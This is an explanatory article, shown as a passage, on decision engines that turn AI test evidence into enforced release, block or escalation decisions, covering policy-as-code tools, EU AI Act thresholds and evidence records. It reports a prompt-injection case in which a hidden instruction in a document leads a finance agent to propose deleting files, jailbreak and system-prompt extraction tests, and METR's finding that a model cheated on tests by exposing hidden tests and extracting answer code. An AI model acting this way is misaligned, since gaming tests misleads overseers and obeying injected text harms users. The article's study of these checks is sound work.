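# Decision engines for AI governance: from test evidence to enforced action

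## What a decision engine is and why one is proposed

In AI governance, a decision engine is software that applies prewritten rules to evidence about an AI system and triggers the resulting action. It can release, block or restrict the system, roll it back to an earlier version, or refer the case to a person. Engineers have used such software for years to enforce rules on cloud servers, and in 2026 several large vendors offered versions that check what AI agents do. Fully automatic engines for weightier decisions, such as whether a company should release a new model, are still largely a proposal.

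*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives an example of the gap a decision engine would fill. An organization runs a chatbot that gives advice bearing on creditworthiness. The chatbot retrieves passages from an index of documents, and a language model uses them to write an answer. The organization assesses the system at launch, as the European Union's AI Act will require for high-risk uses from December 2027. Three weeks later, staff rebuild the index with newer documents, and the share of answers that contain invented claims rises from 4% to 9%. The organization does not reassess the system. The Act requires reassessment only after a "substantial modification", and the documents have changed but the model has not.

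That story is an illustration, not a recorded incident, but the same paper reports a similar measured case at an unnamed company. An advisory chatbot with 84,000 documents answered 12,000 queries a day, and its owners rebuilt the index every week. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the error rate on a fixed set of 500 questions from 3.2% to 7.1%. The team checked 50 answers a day by hand. A sample of that size would typically contain one or two bad answers at the old rate and three or four at the new one, so a single day's check could hardly have revealed the change. If the 500 questions resemble the real traffic, the increase meant several hundred more wrong answers a day.

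### From rule to record

The chatbot's owners could measure errors, but nothing tied the measurement to a consequence. A decision engine links the two through five parts: a rule, evidence, a verdict, an action and a record.

Someone first writes a decision rule, which states what action to take given certain evidence. For the chatbot, the rule might be to ask the new version the 500 questions whenever the index changes, and to keep the old index and alert the risk team if more than 5% of the answers contain invented claims. The 5%, a figure chosen only for this example, is the threshold, the value at which the verdict changes. Asking these questions is an evaluation, a test that measures what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The result is stored as an evidence record, together with its origin, its date and the version of the system it describes. The engine compares the record with the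 rule and returns a verdict.

A verdict has no effect until it reaches an enforcement point, the component that allows or stops whatever is being judged. Here, that would be the script that replaces the old index with the new one. The checkpoint as a whole is a gate, which the new index must pass before it is used for any customer's question. The engine then logs which rule it applied, what evidence it used, and what happened next.

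Paul and Nandy's own rule for this situation is cruder and perhaps wiser. It compares a digital fingerprint of the document collection with the one on file from the last assessment, and any mismatch forces a reassessment, whether the new documents are better or worse. In the measured case, it caught the first of the three rebuilds.

A decision engine can return more than two verdicts. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company-wide AI systems, defines three: allow, deny, and "approve", which suspends the action until a person agrees to it. Handing a case to a person is called escalation. The design also attaches duties to each verdict, such as writing a log entry or notifying someone, which the software carries out once the decision is final.

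An engine can err by letting through something it should have stopped (a false pass) or by stopping something it should have let through (a false block). Moving the threshold usually makes one error rarer and the other more common. A limit of 3% would have spared the chatbot's customers many bad answers, but it would also have rejected the index the company was content with at the start.

### Models, updates and single actions

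A decision engine may judge a whole model, an update to a product already in use, or a single action by an AI agent, and these three tasks require quite different mechanisms.

The decisions made about a model are whether to train it and whether to release it. They are rare, the people who make them can spend days or weeks on the evidence, and a release can be hard to undo. The rules for these decisions are often if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a model turns out to have a stated capability. At the large AI companies, tests and monitors flag possible problems, but people still make most of the major decisions.

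Updates come far more often. They include the credit chatbot's new index, a changed prompt or a newer version of the underlying model. There are minutes or hours to run a fixed set of tests, and a rollback is usually possible. Even so, some designs don't let the software act on its own. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes a system for robots that learn from data. One of its components compares the test results for a new version of the robot's control model with those of the previous version, then recommends that the laboratory deploy it, hold it, roll back or collect more data. An operator must confirm the recommendation before it is carried out. The component is therefore a recommender, because it has the evidence, the verdict and the record but leaves the action to a person.

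The newest kind of decision is whether to allow a single action by an agent, a model that acts through software tools, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. These checks happen at runtime, while the deployed system is operating, and they have to be quick. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced an open-source engine that intercepts every action before execution and, by the company's figures, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond in 99% of cases. The engine considers the proposed action, who asked for it, and the rules, rather than running a set of test questions before each action.

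Google's version, available as a preview, performs such a check. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* (2026) describes a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. One rule allows unreleased quarterly results to go only to addresses inside the company, so the engine allows an email to the controller but blocks one to an outside investor. The agent then opens a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete a folder of forecasts, and it proposes the deletion. The engine blocks this too, because it also compares each action with what the user asked for, and the user had not asked for the deletion.

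A pass for one of these objects does not carry over to the others. The credit chatbot's model was the same before and after the rebuild, so a verdict on the model alone would have missed the problem. The finance agent may run on a model that did well in every test before release and still encounter a poisoned document in use. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that one can ask whether a model's output is correct, but that a single correct output is very little evidence about an agent, which works through many steps, calls tools and changes its surroundings.

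### Dashboards and written policies

Much of what companies describe as AI governance consists of documents and displays. A written policy may forbid the release of a chatbot with a 9% error rate, but nothing happens if somebody releases one. The same is true of a model card, the standard summary sheet that developers publish about a model. Paul and Nandy observe that a card reporting 3% invented claims still reports 3% when the real figure rises to 9%. They do not consider this a defect, because model cards were meant to inform readers rather than to block deployment.

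A dashboard shows current figures, but someone still has to notice the 9% and act on it. In its coverage of cloud software, the trade publication TechTarget distinguished active enforcement, which checks a change before it takes effect and blocks it if it breaks the rules, from passive enforcement, which lets the change through and notifies an administrator.

A single setting can determine whether a system enforces a rule or only reports violations. HashiCorp, a maker of cloud infrastructure software, lets its customers run the same rule at different strengths, and its *Enforcement Levels* explains that the operator chooses the strength outside the rule itself. In the worked example in HashiCorp's *Sentinel policies*, a computing job breaks an "advisory" rule, and the system prints a warning but runs the job anyway. At the "soft mandatory" level, the system rejects an offending job unless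 someone with the right to do so overrides the rule. The "hard mandatory" level permits no override. A company with a decision engine, well-written rules and real evidence therefore has only a dashboard if all its rules are set to advisory.

There are good reasons to begin that way. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for governing company agents, recommends that the engine first only log what agents do, then compute verdicts without applying them while reviewers study where the verdicts differ from existing practice, and only later block a few well-understood kinds of action. TechTarget noted that because a blocking engine sits in the path of every change, its own security and availability start to matter. Its designers must decide in advance whether a missing test result or a crashed engine stops everything (fail-closed) or lets everything through (fail-open).

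### From loan rules to agent rules

The idea of a decision engine predates the current wave of AI. In the early 1990s, firms such as Pegasystems and Fair Isaac sold business rules engines, largely to banks and insurers. These engines kept rules separate from the rest of a program, so staff could change a rule without rewriting the software. A typical rule was to refuse any loan larger than three times the borrower's salary. XACML, a standard first released in 2001 for controlling access to data, also used one component to make each decision and another, placed where the request arrives, to enforce it, and later systems kept this separation.

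The idea's current vocabulary comes from cloud computing. Once a few lines of code could start thousands of servers, companies wanted limits that worked at the same speed. HashiCorp (2017) launched Sentinel as a product for "policy as code", which means writing rules in a formal language that software can evaluate. Its sample rules required every resource to have an identifying tag and barred applications from using more than 500 megabytes of memory. Open Policy Agent, a free alternative, joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for open-source cloud software, in 2018. By 2021, Goldman Sachs and Netflix were using it in production (*Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation*, 2021).

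The AI engines of 2026 developed directly from these tools. Microsoft's toolkit accepts rules in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, and in Cedar, a language from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. In March, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced an engine that checks each request an agent makes to a tool and translates rules from ordinary English into Cedar. The term "decision engine" now appears in a product name. Help Net Security's *Obsidian expands AI agent security with runtime policy enforcement* (2026) reports the launch of a "Runtime Policy Decision Engine" that allows an agent's action, blocks it or asks for human approval.

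In a 2025 article on AI coding assistants, CNCF remarked that older engines are good at clear yes-or-no rules, such as a ban on publicly readable storage, but that AI-generated changes often fall in between. A fixed threshold, such as 500 megabytes, can't determine whether an agent's email serves its user's purpose. Google's engine therefore leaves that judgement to another language model, and Google warns that the verdicts may vary. A rule about loan size gave the same answer every time, but some of the new engines have given up that consistency to cover cases that nobody could write down exactly.

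### Why automate the decision

Vendors' first argument for a decision engine is speed. HashiCorp's *Why Sentinel?* recalls that a person who received an order for 5,000 new machines would probably have written back to ask whether the customer meant it. Automated systems simply start the machines. Automation removed the human check because it was the slowest step, and the engine is meant to restore some check. Agents raise the same problem. Paul and Nandy point out that an agent that looks up data, scores a risk and makes a recommendation in under two seconds has finished before any reviewer could step in.

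The volume of decisions also favors an engine, as the 50 answers out of 12,000 show. Many companies already appear to let some systems act without a person checking each decision. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy EY, cited in Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* (2026), 85% of senior AI executives whose firms use agents said that some of their systems act without a human involved in real time. The figure deserves some caution because the survey covered only American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, and the article citing it is a product announcement by a firm that sells agent controls. If the figure is roughly right, the realistic alternative to an engine is often no check at all, and comparing an engine with a careful human reviewer makes current practice look better than it is. Adding reviewers helps only up to a point, since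 overloaded reviewers tend to approve mechanically.

Consistency is a weaker argument for decision engines than it looks. *Automated Governance Maturity Model* (Flannery, Ignácio and colleagues), a self-assessment guide from CNCF's security group, claims that automated governance enforces rules evenly at scale and reduces human error. This is plausible for rules about storage and memory, but the guide offers no measurements to support it, and an engine that applies a bad rule evenly repeats the mistake in every case.

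A decision engine is also proposed because people and language models can give in to pressure. A deadline or a vice-president may sway a release manager, and a user with a convincing story may sway a language model. The rule in Google's finance example holds "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority" (NDAs are confidentiality agreements). Users can sway an agent more easily than a check that runs outside it, but the pressure then shifts to whoever writes the rules or can switch one from mandatory to advisory. Flannery and colleagues want every exception to require a sign-off and expire after a set time, with software enforcing the expiry.

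### Two doubts

All of this assumes that the engine decides correctly. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) states the condition formally. Let $\mathrm{Conf}(D \mid E)$ be the confidence that a decision $D$ is warranted given the evidence $E$, and let $\tau(D)$ be the confidence that $D$ requires. If $\mathrm{Conf}(D \mid E) < \tau(D)$, those responsible should gather more evidence, add safeguards or postpone the decision. In the paper's hypothetical example, two hospitals deploy the same diagnostic system and get the same results, but one has poorer evidence. Only the other can defend its decision with confidence, because its evidence is traceable and others can verify it.

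A simple engine skips this step. It compares a measured 4.8% with a permitted 5% and passes the new index, whether the 4.8% came from 500 well-chosen questions or from 20 easy ones. Paul and Nandy concede more generally that a pass from their own system certifies only the criteria that someone thought to encode.

The other doubt is about who is responsible when the engine is wrong. There is usually a person to ask about a human decision, but responsibility for an automated one is spread over whoever wrote the rule, chose the threshold, built the test, sold the engine and set its strength, and each of them can blame another. El Filali and Bedar argue that companies must keep their tests, thresholds and grading methods as auditable evidence, because without them accountability turns into justification after the fact. Flannery and colleagues ask for exactly one owner per policy. Both measures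 would help an investigator find out what happened, but neither settles who owes redress to a customer who borrowed money relying on invented advice after the new index had passed at 4.8%.

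## Writing rules that a machine can check

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach "appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". A decision engine can only compare values, so someone has to replace "appropriate" with numbers before the engine can enforce the article. The Act doesn't provide these numbers, and lawyers can argue about which levels are appropriate.

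Paul and Nandy did this exercise for the advisory chatbot whose index rebuilds had raised its error rate. Their main worked example is robustness, which roughly means that a system keeps behaving properly under adverse conditions, including deliberate attack.

### From "appropriate" to a number

The first step is to choose a measure. A program that sorts applications into "accept" and "reject" can be graded with standard accuracy scores, but those scores don't fit a chatbot, which can produce any text. Paul and Nandy's framework, Governance-as-Code, therefore tests the chatbot on a fixed set of hostile inputs and measures the share it resists. Some of the inputs are prompt injections, which hide instructions in text the model reads. Others are jailbreaks, which try to get the model to ignore its restrictions.

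The choice of measure can determine whether a system passes at a given threshold. The other system in the study writes marketing copy, and its safety filter blocked 99.2% of overtly harmful outputs. The same filter let through 34% of 150 test cases built to be technically true but misleading. If the pass mark were 95% blocked, the filter would pass on the first measure and fail on the second. Article 15 doesn't mention either measure.

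For the threshold, Paul and Nandy propose a formula:

$$\tau_{\text{deploy}} = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta)$$

Here $\tau_{\text{baseline}}$ is the robustness that the provider claimed in its technical documentation, $\delta$ is the largest drop below that claim that the provider will tolerate, and $\tau_{\text{floor}}$ is a minimum for the field. The system must reach the floor or the claim minus the tolerance, whichever is higher. The floor prevents a provider from passing just by claiming very little.

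Since the provider writes both the baseline and the tolerance, most of the protection comes from the floor. Paul and Nandy would take it from a published benchmark, such as HELM, a broad set of tests for language models, or from an official standard once one exists. A benchmark is an awkward substitute, because a score of 90% on a public test isn't comparable to 90% on a company's own set of attacks. Official standards are late. Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues report in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) that the first European one was still out for public comment. Until the EU formally lists that standard, a company that follows it gets no legal presumption of compliance.

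The lack of standards has also delayed the duty itself. Paul and Nandy wrote that the Act's high-risk provisions would take full effect on 2 August 2026, and they presented their framework as a way to meet that deadline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS. The European Parliament backed a delay in March with the stated aim of having standards and guidance ready in time, PubAffairs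 Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reported. A company that encodes Article 15 now is preparing for a duty that doesn't bind it yet, and it has to set its own minimum threshold.

Finally, the rule must specify which test it accepts as evidence, which version, and how recent the result must be. A machine can check the rule only if that evidence was recorded, and setting up the logging may take longer than writing the rule. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organizations build such duties into working AI systems. One of those studies looked at 85 open-source projects that use software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. It found that even these developers mostly logged ordinary technical figures and rarely kept the fairness results.

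### The rule, line by line

In plain pseudocode, with invented numbers, a robustness rule built on the formula could look like this:

```
RULE robustness
1  baseline  = 0.95    # technical documentation, section 4
2  tolerance = 0.02    # risk committee, 12 May
3  floor     = 0.90    # published benchmark
4  threshold = max(floor, baseline - tolerance)
5  result    = latest attack test of this exact version
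6  if there is no result, or it is over 7 days old: BLOCK
7  if result.share_resisted < threshold: BLOCK
8  otherwise: ALLOW
9  save the inputs, their sources, the result and the verdict
```

Lines 1 to 3 declare the three inputs, and the note after each number gives its source. Line 4 applies the formula. The baseline minus the tolerance is 0.93, which is above the floor, so the threshold is 0.93. Line 5 fetches the evidence record and ties it to one version, because a test of last month's chatbot is weak evidence about today's. Line 6 makes the rule fail-closed, so a version without a fresh result is not released. Line 7 compares the result with the threshold, and line 8 lets the version through if no earlier line has stopped it. Line 9 stores the numbers with the verdict so that an auditor can later see which limit applied that day.

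Governance-as-Code adds a check that the threshold isn't below the floor. The check can never fail with line 4 in place, but it would catch a team that skipped the formula and typed in a threshold that was too low.

Small changes to the inputs can decide the outcome. Of Paul and Nandy's 200 attacks on the chatbot, 8% drew out advice it was supposed to refuse, so it resisted 92%. The rule above would block the chatbot, but would have passed it if the risk committee had written 0.03 instead of 0.02 in line 2. The chatbot did worse on another test, revealing its operator's hidden instructions in 23% of attempts. Paul and Nandy report that both results broke the limit they had calculated for it. Their account of the case doesn't give the baseline, tolerance or floor behind that limit, which is odd because their main demand is that such numbers be open.

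### Forty-three checks

Governance-as-Code contains 43 such checks. Each must return pass or fail, leave a record that names the article of the Act it serves, and declare any number it relies on. Paul and Nandy write the checks in Rego, and Open Policy Agent evaluates them at three points in a system's life.

| Module | Checks | Subject | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 | where the training data and retrieved documents came from | before deployment |
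| Risk registry | 8 | known risks, and changes since the last assessment | before deployment |
| Robustness testing | 9 | resistance to attack | at the deployment gate |
| Output monitoring | 5 | bias, transparency, marking of generated content | at the deployment gate |
| Oversight hooks | 7 | whether people can review and intervene | at runtime |
| Audit logging | 7 | completeness and safekeeping of the records | at runtime |

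Many of the 43 modules are much easier to write than the robustness rule. One data lineage check tests whether the company that made the underlying language model has published the summary of its training data that the Act requires. The chatbot passed this check. It failed another, on the data its owner had used to adapt the model, because a third of the 42,000 examples came from a contractor with no documented quality process. Checks like these hardly need a threshold, because they only test whether a document exists. Other modules require a reassessment after certain changes or assign each action to one of three modes of human oversight.

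Bias is at the difficult end. Article 10 asks providers to examine their data for "possible biases", and a chatbot's bias may lie in its tone or in how much it warns people. Governance-as-Code handles this by asking the same question many times while changing only one hint about the person who asks, such as age band, income bracket, nationality or gender. For each answer the software measures eight things:

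- whether the advice is positive or negative in tone
- the balance between words of caution and words of opportunity
- the amount of hedging
- the number of direct instructions
- the reading level
- the number of claims per hundred tokens (words or pieces of words)
- the frequency of disclaimers and refusals
- the number of specific figures on offer

The system fails if any of the eight differs between groups by more than chance would explain. The chatbot failed on three of them, most clearly on the balance of caution and opportunity and on the number of direct instructions. The marketing system failed on two, in its descriptions of beauty products.

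The full set of pre-deployment checks adds about 45 minutes to each chatbot release, and the attacks take 32 of those minutes. The checks are short enough to run on every weekly rebuild of the index, a frequency no manual audit could match.

### The comparison with a manual audit

Paul and Nandy compared the framework with the method companies use now, in which a team of lawyers and engineers goes through the articles by hand. The team found eight problems in the chatbot and four in the marketing system, and Governance-as-Code found all twelve. The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours of work and the automated one took 18, hence the claimed saving of about 75%. Paul and Nandy give no such figures for the marketing system.

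People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing the failures that the software had flagged. The software gathered the evidence, but people still made most of the judgements. Paul and Nandy don't say how long it took to write the 43 checks or fit them to these two systems. A company with one chatbot and one audit a year might never recover that time, whereas one with fifty chatbots probably would.

The score of twelve out of twelve was measured against the manual audit, so it doesn't count any problem that both methods missed. Paul and Nandy also don't report how many additional problems the software flagged that the experts would have dismissed, so nobody can estimate its rate of false blocks. Nor do they say whether the people who wrote the checks already knew what the auditors had found. Even if the checks were written independently of the audit, twelve problems is a small sample, and an engine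 that misses one problem in five would still catch all twelve about 7% of the time.

Almost every problem on the chatbot's list is something missing: no reassessment after the rebuilds, no bias tests, no attack tests, no log of a setting that makes answers vary, no review of edited prompts. Software finds missing items most easily. The two cases make it credible that an engine can do an auditor's fact-finding on a system its owner has neglected. They offer little evidence about a well-run system, where the audit would depend on whether the existing tests are good enough.

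Paul and Nandy acknowledge part of this. They write that their "failures" are gaps relative to their own reading of the Act, and they ask for trials in health care, policing and education. They also list three violations serious enough to draw a penalty. Two concern human oversight and risk management, which are high-risk duties and so, under the new calendar, won't apply to the chatbot before December 2027. The third is the marketing system's failure to mark its texts as machine-made. AKOS gives 2 December 2026 as the date from which that duty applies to systems already on the market before August 2026.

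### Checks during training, and rules for agents

Governance-as-Code checks a system before release and while it runs. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues put the checks into the training process instead, so training produces the evidence along with the model. They build on OSCAL, a security-controls format developed by NIST, the US standards institute. The US government requires companies that want to sell it cloud services to use OSCAL, so tools for reading and checking OSCAL files already exist.

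OSCAL had no vocabulary for AI, so the team added 16 properties. Like the pseudocode, several specify the measure, the comparison, the threshold, and whether a failure stops the process, triggers a warning or is only logged. Others link the check to a numbered entry in the company's risk register and to the policy behind it. Three have no counterpart in ordinary engineering files. They record why the threshold is defensible, how much remaining risk the company accepts, and which consultation with affected people supported the decision.

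The team tried this on a simple credit-scoring model with a public set of 1,000 loan records. Before training, the software compared how often an outcome occurred in different groups. The lowest permitted ratio between women and men was 0.80, and the file recorded the reason for this limit, the "four-fifths rule" from a 1978 American guideline on employment discrimination. The measured ratio was 0.818, which passed. For age groups, the ratio was 0.286, well below the limit of 0.50, so the software automatically added the failure to a list of repairs. The team then adjusted the data for gender, and the finished model met its limits on accuracy and gender, but the age problem stayed on the list.

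The published figure passes narrowly, but the underlying rates in the same results, 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, give a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues don't explain why the two figures differ. An engine would continue if it received the published figure and stop if it received the one calculated from the rates.

In the second trial, the same software ran alongside a model that outlines organs in CT scans and produced 37 evaluation results, but the team doesn't report what they were. The trial shows little more than that the format can accommodate a very different kind of model. The team has not tried it on language models. The first author also founded the company that develops the software.

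For an agent's individual actions, Governance-as-Code mainly determines how closely people oversee each one. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file that accompanies a deployed agent and lists what it may do, what it must never do and when it must ask a person. Compliance specialists write the card and engineers make the agent conform to it, so programmers don't have to interpret banking law. In the paper's example, a British payments agent may make a payment of up to £2,000 if the customer's identity check has passed, the risk score is below 0.70, the device looks trustworthy and the customer has paid this recipient before. A risk score of 0.70 or more sends the payment to a person, and a match on a sanctions list stops the payment.

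The three rules that Mavračić prints don't settle every case. A low-risk payment of £3,000 to a familiar recipient is too large for the rule that allows payments and fits neither of the other two. A small payment made from an unexpected country fits both the rule that allows payments and the rule that escalates them. Other rules in the card, or a stated order of precedence, may settle such cases. The program that validates the cards might not detect them, because the checks Mavračić lists concern form: whether every section is present, whether the expiry date comes after the start date, and whether each rule ends in one of the three permitted verdicts. His examples pass validation, so they are well-formed, but he doesn't report a trial in which an agent followed one.

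A rule can also fail silently. Sharma and Kunkel (2026), in *Ontological Knowledge Blocks*, describe a system in which people write each duty as a short structured entry and a compiler turns the entries into checks, always in the same way. They warn that a check that refers to the wrong category of record will find nothing to examine and raise no alarm, so the result will look exactly like compliance. They propose adding an automatic test for such mismatches. Any company that writes rules by hand needs something similar, such as a deliberately faulty record that the engine must reject.

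Before choosing a format, a company has to decide which of its duties belong in one. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers a method for this, which begins by rewriting each duty in seven parts: who acts, what they do, what the action affects, under which condition, what the engine decides, what evidence remains and who is responsible for the rule. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" fits this form easily. The purchasing agent creates an order for a vendor. The engine looks the vendor up on a list, allows or refuses the order, and signs a record. The purchasing department owns the rule.

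Koch then asks whether the duty suits a check at the moment of action. It does if software has all the relevant information beforehand, the rule is precise, it takes little ethical judgement, the harm would be hard to undo and the outcome leaves clear evidence. In his example, a rule that a person must approve purchases above €5,000 meets these tests, but a demand that supplier rankings be "fair, explainable, and contestable" does not. He assigns that demand to careful design, regular audits and human review. He adds that checks at the moment of action work best if the agent has only the tools and passwords that its task requires. The method is sensible but, as Koch acknowledges, untested.

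### The case for computational compliance

In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) make the stronger claim that companies will be able to comply with AI law only by using algorithms that check and correct a system throughout its life.

Cost is part of their argument. They cite an estimate that complying with the AI Act could take up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system, and a system sold worldwide has to satisfy several such laws. But they think manual compliance would fail even with unlimited money. Modern AI products may combine dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, with more training data than any team can read. These products also change constantly, so the version that experts assess may no longer exist by the time they finish, as with the chatbot that is rebuilt weekly but manually audited only once a quarter.

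Marino and Lane divide the work between two programs. An "Inspector" examines the system and reports any breach in enough detail for it to be repaired. A "Mechanic" then makes the repair, perhaps by filtering the training data or retraining the model, and calls the Inspector again. The two repeat this until the Inspector finds nothing wrong. If they keep repeating it without progress, the surrounding software may pause the AI system. Marino and Lane consider a false pass worse than a false block, because it leaves the breach in place, but they note that a false block can also do damage by triggering repairs that a compliant system didn't need.

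No such pair of programs exists yet. The Inspector would need complete and current information about the system, including trustworthy information from suppliers who may not want to share it. Marino and Lane list verifying this information as an open problem. A poor Inspector would also approve poor repairs. Marino and Lane propose testing the quality of both programs on a collection of complete AI systems that human experts have labelled as compliant or not. They expect trouble with the labels because experts may disagree about what the law requires.

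The argument makes a stronger case that manual compliance fails than that the alternative works. If nobody knows how to measure what a law requires, faster inspection won't help. Marino and Lane accept this, discuss critics who hold that compliance isn't a yes-or-no matter, and concede that real grey areas would threaten the value of the project. The argument also leaves out other options. For example, companies could change high-risk systems less often, and legislators could write simpler duties. The chatbot audit supports the more modest conclusion that software should gather the evidence, because people can't keep up, and that people should continue to judge what it means.

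### What resists encoding

According to Koch, fairness, proportionality and effects on society are hard to encode because they require judgement in context. One can always write some rule about fairness, but it may capture only part of the original duty.

The bias test in Governance-as-Code can wrongly fail a chatbot or wrongly pass one. Good financial advice should sometimes differ between people. A man of 64 with modest savings ought to hear more about risk than a woman of 30 with a high income, and the test varies both age and income, so a chatbot could fail for giving suitable advice. The balance of caution and opportunity was among the most marked differences in the real chatbot, and Paul and Nandy don't say whether age, income or something else produced it. A chatbot that steered older customers towards a costlier loan would pass if it gave everyone the same tone and as many caveats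 and figures. Paul and Nandy accept that their eight measures will miss some biases, and they call them a minimum.

Sharma and Kunkel use a cruder measure for a system that shares out computing time between research groups. Their rule takes the difference between two groups' hours, divides it by the larger allocation, and reports a breach if the result exceeds a declared limit. Two groups with 100 and 80 hours score 0.2, whether or not the group with 80 hours wanted more. They describe the rule as an illustration and say that choosing a fairness measure is a governance decision. Other verdicts also depend on which rules are chosen. In another of their tests, the same decision record, which lacked an explanation, failed the rules they had written for the EU and passed those for the United States and China.

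Mavračić is more optimistic. He thinks Policy Cards can also hold ethical commitments, for instance as fairness thresholds, with a priority label to settle conflicts between a commitment and the agent's performance goals. But the label only records a decision that somebody has already made, and making that decision is the hard part. Nirujan and colleagues found that many of the approaches they reviewed still depend on people to interpret broad principles by hand, and that different people interpret the same principle differently. They call this the "Policy-to-Code Gap".

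This leads to a political objection. Words like "appropriate" leave room for regulators, courts and standards bodies to weigh customers' safety against the cost to companies, which they have some authority to do. An engineer who enters 0.02 as the tolerance makes that decision for everyone who uses the chatbot, without a mandate and perhaps without realizing it.

Paul and Nandy reply that people can at least challenge a declared number. Their system stores the baseline, the tolerance and the floor, along with the source of each, so an assessor can dispute any of them. The reply is persuasive because manual audits also depend on a limit. An auditor who finds a chatbot robust enough has some limit in mind, and nobody can dispute it if the auditor hasn't stated it.

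Anyone who reads the limits in the credit-scoring file can ask why the ratio between age groups may fall to 0.50 when the ratio between women and men must reach 0.80, or why an American guideline on employment should govern European loans. In a conventional report, those questions might never come up. But software can only check that the justification field has been filled in, not that the reason is a good one. People also need to see the file before they can challenge it. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues say that theirs is meant for engineers and regulators, and that accountability to the public would require a separate, readable version. Without one, a rejected applicant is unlikely to learn that the ratio between age groups was allowed to fall to 0.50.

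Some designs take the decision away from the engineer. Mavračić gives it to compliance specialists, and Sharma and Kunkel require a human compliance engineer to approve each entry before it becomes a check. This brings in people who know the law, though they may well work for the company whose product is under test. A European standard that set a number would answer the objection better, since the number would come from outside the company. Adopting an official figure in Paul and Nandy's design would mean changing only line 3 of the rule, because the floor is a declared input.

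## How far test results can be trusted as input

Two engineers can attack the same chatbot and report that it resisted 94% and 88% of the attacks, without either making a mistake. One may have counted partial refusals as resistance and the other as failure. With a threshold of 93%, the engine would release the chatbot on the first result and block it on the second. The engine can detect this difference in scoring only if the evidence record includes the test conditions as well as the score.

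### What a record must contain

A usable record needs at least six fields besides the score. The entries here are invented for the credit chatbot.

| Field | Example | What could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | fingerprints of the model, prompt and index | the team tested last month's index |
| Test set | 200 attacks, third edition | somebody dropped the hardest attacks |
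| Test software | the program that sent the attacks, with its settings | the chatbot ran without its usual tools |
| Scoring rule | a half-refusal counts as failure | a lenient grader raised the score |
| Date | 12 May | the result is a year old |
| Tester | internal security team, with full access | the developers graded their own work |

An engine can refuse any record with an empty field, but it can't detect a false entry. Detecting one requires that someone other than the tester be able to retrace the result, a property *The AI Evaluability Gap* calls verifiability. The paper lists six properties that evidence needs, including verifiability and calibration (stated confidence should match how often such judgements prove right). By design, it doesn't specify how to combine the six into a single confidence score. An engineer could use the list as a checklist, but would need another source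 for how to calculate the score.

### One model and three time horizons

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June on a suite of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against confusing this measure with how long the model can run.

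METR detected more cheating in the model than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as gaining a better result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model revealed the hidden tests by concealing code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

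The estimate then depended on how METR treated those attempts. Under a hypothetical rule, a company won't release a model with a horizon of 40 hours or more until a risk committee has examined it.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon (95% range) | Verdict at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | release |
| Leave out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | hold |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | hold |

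METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so an engine that followed it would release the model. But none of the three ways to treat cheating is plainly right. Cheating doesn't show whether a model can do the work, so counting it as success probably overstates the model's ability, while counting it as failure may understate it. For a rule meant to catch powerful models, understating ability is the dangerous error. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

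METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art and wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. A rule that uses only the horizon can't take that other evidence into account. The record therefore also needs a field where the tester can mark a result as unreliable, and the rule should send those results to a person.

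The 40-hour limit is also hard to test against. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer, which makes measurements in that range unstable. A company could adopt the limit, run the test exactly as METR does, and never get a usable result near 40 hours. Whoever sets a threshold needs to check first that the test can measure reliably at that level.

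The tester's name is also limited evidence of its independence. METR is a separate organization from OpenAI, but it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR writes that both sides understood the review to be about confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions as a result. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In return, METR got a "railfree" version of the model and its raw reasoning, which a tester without such an agreement would probably have lacked. A good record would include these terms because they affect what the tester could find and publish.

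### Two scores on the same day

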